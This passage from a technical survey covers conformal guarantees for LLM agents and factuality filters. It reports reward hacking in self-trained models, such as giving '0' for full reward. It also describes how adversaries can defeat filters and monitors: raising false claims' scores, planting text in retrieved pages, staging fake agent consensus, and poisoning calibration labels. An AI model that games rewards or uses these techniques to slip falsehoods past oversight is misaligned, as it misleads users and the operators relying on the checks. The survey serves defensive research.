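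The method sends a question to a person when its conformal set contains more than one option. After the last round, this happened for 81.9% of the 586 MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents agreed on a wrong answer, and for 31.9% of the questions on which they agreed on the right one. The rates varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong ones. Simple cut-offs on the highest probability or on entropy caught 79.4% to 80.0% of wrong agreements overall, so the main advantage of the conformal sets is their coverage guarantee.

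That guarantee doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with a single option left. Such a system has four chances to accept a wrong answer, much like an agent that retries. On engineering questions, answers accepted in the first two rounds were about 97% correct, but those first accepted in the third were 84.6% correct and those in the fourth 70.0%, though the last figure comes from only about ten questions. Allowing a 1.25% error rate at each round would guarantee an overall error rate of at most 5% for any stopping rule, but it would need at least 79 calibration questions and produce larger sets.

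### Guarantees that hold at every step

An operator who checks a run twenty times as it unfolds has twenty chances of a false alarm. A time-uniform guarantee limits the probability that an error ever occurs, however often the operator checks and whenever they stop. Xie recommends such guarantees for language models because people repeat prompts and use outputs selectively. Xie also proposes testing continuously for changes in the system's behavior and, after an alarm, suspending the old guarantees until someone recalibrates.

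Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, provide a time-uniform guarantee for agents. A second model scores the run after every step, and the method computes

Mₜ = P(scores so far | the run will fail) / P(scores so far | the run will succeed).

In a run that will succeed, this ratio behaves like the wealth of the gambler in Kotte's tests, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so the method estimates their ratio with a classifier. To allow for errors in the estimate, it records the highest estimated ratio in each successful calibration run and sets the alarm threshold from those values, so each successful run counts as one example regardless of its length.

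The number of successful runs n must be at least log δ / log(1−α), where δ is the permitted chance that the calibration fails. Sadhuka and colleagues assign nine-tenths of the total error to α and one-tenth to δ. For a total of 5%, α is 0.045 and δ is 0.005, which requires 116 successful runs, or about 190 runs in all if the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Estimating the ratio takes further runs.

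The guarantee limits how often the system raises an alarm about a successful run. It doesn't limit how many failing runs go unnoticed, although the operator can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to control that instead. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. At these rates, if 60% of runs succeed, about 18% of the runs without an alarm still fail. Using the second model's scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 60% of successful ones.

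As with claim filtering, the value of the guarantee depends on the score. In runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps it had taken. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so they recommend reporting calibration separately for different points in a run.

Conformal methods can also describe an agent's general standing, as distinct from what it does on a task. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) scored 50 agents on a combination of benchmarks, adoption, public sentiment and software maintenance, and forecast those scores. Their intervals for 24 hours ahead covered the score 80.4% of the time on average, against a target of 80%. For 15 agents with volatile ratings, coverage was 64.6%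 with a common threshold and 80.4% with a separate one. They also proposed limits on the uncertainty for two agents in sequence, but tested these only in simulation and left time-uniform monitoring to future work.

### Which results concern factuality?

| Work | What the guarantee covers | What counts as an error | Factuality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | The filtered final answer | It contains an unsupported claim | Yes |
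| Prinster and colleagues, claim filter | A filtered medical answer | The share of kept claims that are false | Yes |
| Prinster and colleagues, policy control | The next action, on average | It violates a constraint | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A set of options at a fixed round | The correct option is missing | Only for multiple-choice answers |
| Li | The prediction sets at all stages | A correct label is missing | No |
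| *Conf-Gen* | A set of attempts at a task | No attempt succeeds | No |
| *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* | A stretch of a run | The decisive error lies outside it | No |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | A successful run, at every step | The system ever raises an alarm | No |
| Gao and colleagues | A forecast of an agent's score | The score falls outside the interval | No |

Both factuality results for free text apply only to finished answers, so neither limits the chance that an agent acts on a false claim partway through a task.

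## Can someone make false claims pass the filter?

The operator sets a filter's threshold using answers that nobody was trying to corrupt. An adversary can then choose a prompt, a document or a message for its effect on the scores. In the example with nine calibration answers, the threshold was 0.80, so the filter deletes a false claim with a score of 0.60 but keeps the same claim if someone raises its score to 0.81.

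An adversary can wait for the operator to estimate the current mix of prompts and then change tactics, so there may be no stable distribution to reweight toward. Drift usually has causes unrelated to the filter, such as a new tax law, and the new mix of prompts often lasts long enough to estimate. Even the convincing false claims that Chen and colleagues planted in test answers came from a fixed procedure, which an operator can imitate during calibration.

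As with easy and hard prompts, the average error rate is a poor guide to the error rate for the people an adversary targets. If a filter's error rate is 10% on ordinary answers and an adversary gets a false claim into every answer to 5% of the prompts, the overall rate rises only to 14.5%.

Some adversaries may prefer to make the system useless rather than get false claims through. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, distinguish attacks that remove labels from a prediction set from attacks that add them. Adding labels corresponds to making a claim filter delete true claims, which the error rate does not reveal because empty answers count as correct.

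Data can also react to a system without anyone meaning harm. If an assistant keeps claims that several websites support, publishers have a reason to repeat one another. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, describe the strength of such reactions by a number L:

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where D(f) is the distribution of data that results from using predictor f, TV is total variation distance, and d measures how far apart two predictors are. They want coverage to hold at the point where repeated retraining settles down. If L is below 1, this takes more calibration data by a factor of order 1/(1−L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment and still exclude any label.

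The proof compares two environments with a yes-or-no label. In the first, the share of "yes" labels is always slightly above the current prediction, and in the second it is always slightly below. A finite sample is not enough to tell them apart, but retraining drives the prediction close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second, so only the set {yes, no} is safe in both. This is a worst case, and real users may react less. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a method that keeps its coverage when people change their inputs in response to a model.

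### The exposed parts

| Part | When someone could change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | After calibration | New wording changes the scores or the answer |
| Retrieved documents | Before or after calibration | Planted text counts as support for a false claim |
| Messages from other agents | After calibration | The model adopts a false claim and rates it highly |
| Calibration labels | Before calibration | False claims labeled as true lower the threshold |
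| The model that writes the answers | During training | It learns to write claims that score well, true or not |

Wording matters most for filters that ask a model how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered questions and instructions while trying to preserve their meaning. This cut average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers, including every originally correct answer in some settings. Most of the defenses they tried had no effect or made things worse. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are now old. The attacks aimed to lower confidence, which would mostly make a filter delete more claims. They therefore don't show how easily someone could raise the score of a false claim.

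False text planted in the pages a model reads can sharply lower its accuracy while its confidence stays high. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports tests of four model configurations on 1,440 tasks, with and without such text. On clean pages, the calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was below 4% for all four. When the pages contained planted false conclusions, the accuracy of one model, Jev 1.13, fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its mean confidence was still 83.4%. A filtering threshold based on its confidence on clean pages would have let many of these errors through.

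### Coverage under peer pressure

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how messages from other agents affect the coverage of prediction sets. They calibrated the sets on the answers that four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave when working alone on multiple-choice questions from two datasets. Then they showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models unanimously gave a wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. It rose to about 94% when the other models disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer.

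In one run, the false consensus removed the correct option from the set for 19.8% of questions and added it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 points. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma-2-9B. These two models were about equally confident when they worked alone, but the conversation lowered the probability of the correct option by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did little better than the 7B model, with 63% coverage. Newer models may resist better, although the debating agents described earlier also converged on wrong answers.

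Reweighting by question changes nothing here, because the questions are the same as during calibration and every density ratio is therefore 1. The model now gives the correct option a different score for the same question. This would be a covariate shift if the operator treated the conversation as part of the input. But as Hu and Su point out, the adversary writes the conversation and can rewrite it after seeing the operator's estimate, so the ratio has no fixed numerator.

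Averaging the four models' probabilities did not help either, because all four read the same conversation. Recalibrating the averaged system on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but only by widening the sets. The minimum probability for including an option dropped from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Recalibration did not make the models harder to mislead, and it requires the operator to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

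This experiment tested prediction sets, which fail when a correct option scores too low, whereas a claim filter fails when a false claim scores too high. The two failures are related, because a model that moves probability from the right option to the wrong one would probably also give the wrong one a high score as a claim. The general argument about reweighting also applies to filters, but the 74% figure does not. Where a prediction set would get wider, a filter would use a higher threshold and delete more text.

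A claim filter can score each claim in a fresh session without the other agents' messages, so a claim that the model accepted only under pressure from them may get a low score. The guarantee still would not apply, because answers written under pressure may contain different errors from the calibration answers.

### Training against the score

A developer can unintentionally weaken a filter by training the answering model to earn high factuality scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of supported claims leads to shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well can lead to irrelevant answers. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in their early experiments said he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. These facts are true, so a filter should keep them. Adding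 a reward for overall quality helped, and the final model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, with no loss of helpfulness.

Training a model to agree with itself is more dangerous for a filter that scores claims by frequency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training of this kind led models to give almost the same final answer to every prompt, and accuracy collapsed. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out the right results for a chemistry problem and a physics problem, then gave "0" as the final answer to both and received the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is true. Such training does not always fail, and *Wrong Votes,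 Right Gradients* (2026) describes when it works as an open question.

After a collapse like this, a false claim can appear in every sampled answer and so get the highest possible frequency score, which passes the old threshold. Recalibrating after training restores the guarantee, because the model is no longer changing, but if such claims are common enough, the new threshold removes every claim. Developers who want the score to stay informative should therefore not use it in training.

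### Poisoned calibration data

Random labeling errors mostly make a filter stricter. Someone who wants false claims to pass would label false claims as true but never the reverse, which lowers the safe thresholds of the answers that contain them.

With 500 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the filter's threshold is the 451st smallest safe threshold. An adversary could lower the safe thresholds of 25 answers to the minimum possible value. If those answers are a random sample, the filter's threshold becomes the 426th smallest of the 475 untouched values, and coverage is 426/476, or 89.5%. If they are the 25 answers with the highest safe thresholds, the filter's threshold becomes the 426th smallest of the original 500 values, and coverage falls to 426/501, or 85.0%. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) covers the random case. The ordinary guarantee then applies to new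 examples from the same contaminated mixture, but clean examples need a separate bound.

An operator who can limit the number of corrupted calibration examples can recover the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, assume that an adversary has changed at most m examples. They search all calibration sets within m changes of the observed one and use the most cautious threshold. This guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for a clean new example, whichever calibration examples the adversary changed.

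If a changed example can take any value, the search reduces to moving m places up the sorted list, because m changes can shift the original threshold by at most m places. For m = 25, the filter uses the 476th value and deletes as much as it would at α = 0.05. This works up to m = 49. With 50 corrupted answers, a tenth of the total, the required position is past the end of the list, so the filter deletes everything.

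Scholten and Günnemann instead divide the calibration data into separate parts, compute a prediction set from each, and keep the labels that appear in enough of the sets. One corrupted example affects only one part. They derive the required number of votes from a binomial distribution, which treats the sets as independent even though they all concern the same new example. A simple majority vote avoids that assumption but only guarantees an error rate of at most 2α.

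More data does not remove the problem if the corrupted share stays the same. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) bounds the effect of contamination on the length of prediction intervals for numbers. Part of the bound depends only on the contaminated shares of the training and calibration data, so it does not shrink as the sample grows.

### Bounded changes to the input

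For tampering after calibration, Zargarbashi and colleagues define robust coverage as

P(the set for x̃ contains the correct label) ≥ 1−α for every x̃ in B(x),

where x is the original input and B(x) contains all the versions an adversary could produce. The method gives each label the best score it could have for any input in B(x), so the set includes every label that the original input might have justified. Unlike a defense that has merely withstood known attacks, this holds against every attack within B(x).

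A claim filter would have to make the opposite adjustment. If tampering can raise a claim's score by at most Δ, the filter should keep only claims that score above q̂ + Δ. In the example with nine calibration answers, a Δ of 0.1 would raise the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 and leave only the claim that scored 0.95. This works if the tampering affects only the scores. But changing the prompt can also make the model write different claims, which have no original score to compare with. This problem doesn't arise in classification, where the labels stay the same.

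The usual way to find Δ is to average the score over many randomly altered copies of the input, because this average changes only slowly as the input changes. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that this often makes prediction sets too large. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation by using a single altered copy. For conformal risk control, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the operator must find the worst-case loss for every calibration example, which is itself difficult.

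### What is a small change in meaning?

Researchers can limit changes to an image by how much its pixel values change, but text has no equally natural measure. *S-GBT* (2026) takes a common approach and allows each word to be replaced by one of its nearest neighbors in an embedding space. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word then has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Some of them may reverse its meaning, since words like "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. The set may exclude a complete rewording that means the same thing, and it does exclude a newly planted document, which is not a small change by any measure.

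In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) generate several paraphrases of a multiple-choice question and combine the scores, which avoids measuring distance. If only new questions are reworded, coverage holds under the assumption that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. For example, "Which city serves as France's capital?" would have to lead to the same paraphrases, equally often, as "What is the capital of France?" Coverage was generally near the target in their tests, but these used automatic paraphrases, whereas an adversary would look for wordings where the assumption fails.

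### Calibrating on attacks and using protected evidence

Operators can also calibrate on data that includes the attacks they expect. Qian and Xing (2025) found that calibrating with a well-chosen attack strength kept coverage close to the target for later attacks across a range of strengths (*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*).

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this on language models that classify network traffic. When random changes to the traffic came from the same distribution in calibration and testing, the theorem applied and coverage returned to about the 95% target. On one dataset, coverage rose from 39% to 95%, but the average prediction set contained 4.2 of the five labels. On another, reweighting raised coverage from 85% to only 90%. An attacker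 who could repeatedly query the model's score still reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points, because the changes were no longer random draws.

Li's second method computes the score only from features that the attacker cannot affect. If tampering leaves those features unchanged, the score and the prediction set stay the same, however much the attacker knows. The features stayed identical in all 180 attempted attacks, but restricting the method to them lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Removing only the features under the attacker's direct control was not enough, because others, such as a rate calculated from a packet count, depend on them.

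For factual claims, the equivalent is to score against evidence that the adversary cannot edit, such as a medical reference work stored before the conversation began. The adversary can also influence evidence indirectly. A news article that repeats a tampered web page is not protected evidence, even if nobody has edited the article itself.

### Independent checks

If an adversary could tamper with any source, an operator can combine several sources and assume that most are sound. *PRA-RAG* (2026) does this with retrieved passages by looking for a result that most combinations of passages agree on. This method reduced the success rate of one attack to as little as 1%.

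*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) proves a coverage guarantee for a related system. Several nodes, each with its own documents, score the possible answers to a question. At most A of the K nodes may send arbitrary scores, for instance because of instructions hidden in a document. Simply averaging the scores can miss the coverage target, because bad nodes can distort both the threshold and the scores of new answers. The method instead considers every group of at least K−A nodes, any of which could be the honest one. With 16 nodes and A = 2, there are 137 such groups. Each group uses the same members for calibration and for the new question, and the method keeps an answer if at least one group would keep it. Because the honest group is among them, coverage is at least 1−α whatever the bad nodes send.

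Because deletion is the safe choice, a claim filter would have to keep a claim only if every possible honest group would keep it. Dubey and colleagues' guarantee assumes an honest calibration set and excludes forged identities. It also depends on the declared limit, A. If sixteen nodes all consult the same tampered encyclopedia, they could exceed any reasonable value of A, much as the models in Hu and Su's test all followed the same conversation.

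### A useful baseline or false assurance?

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that conformal methods add a weakness, because an attacker can easily violate the exchangeability assumption. Prediction sets under attack may then greatly overstate certainty, or remain valid but become too large to use. A reader who sees "90% factual" cannot tell that the assumption has failed, and may check the output less than they would without the number.

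The argument for keeping the guarantee as a baseline is that without one, an operator does not know the error rate even when nobody interferes. The robust versions also come with a stated limit on tampering, which an uncalibrated confidence score lacks. This seems the better argument for a closed collection of documents with trusted editors. It is much weaker for an agent that reads the open web or takes messages from strangers, unless the operator states the assumption about tampering along with the percentage.

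Routine checks are a poor substitute for that assumption. In the earlier example, an operator recalibrates if at least 16 of 100 randomly chosen answers contain a false claim. If an adversary succeeds with 1% of all answers, the overall error rate rises from 10% to only 10.9%, and the chance of recalibration rises from about 4% to 7.5%. But if all the affected answers are among the 10% that draw on outside documents, the error rate in that group is 19%. Checking 100 random answers from that group would lead to recalibration about 80% of the time.
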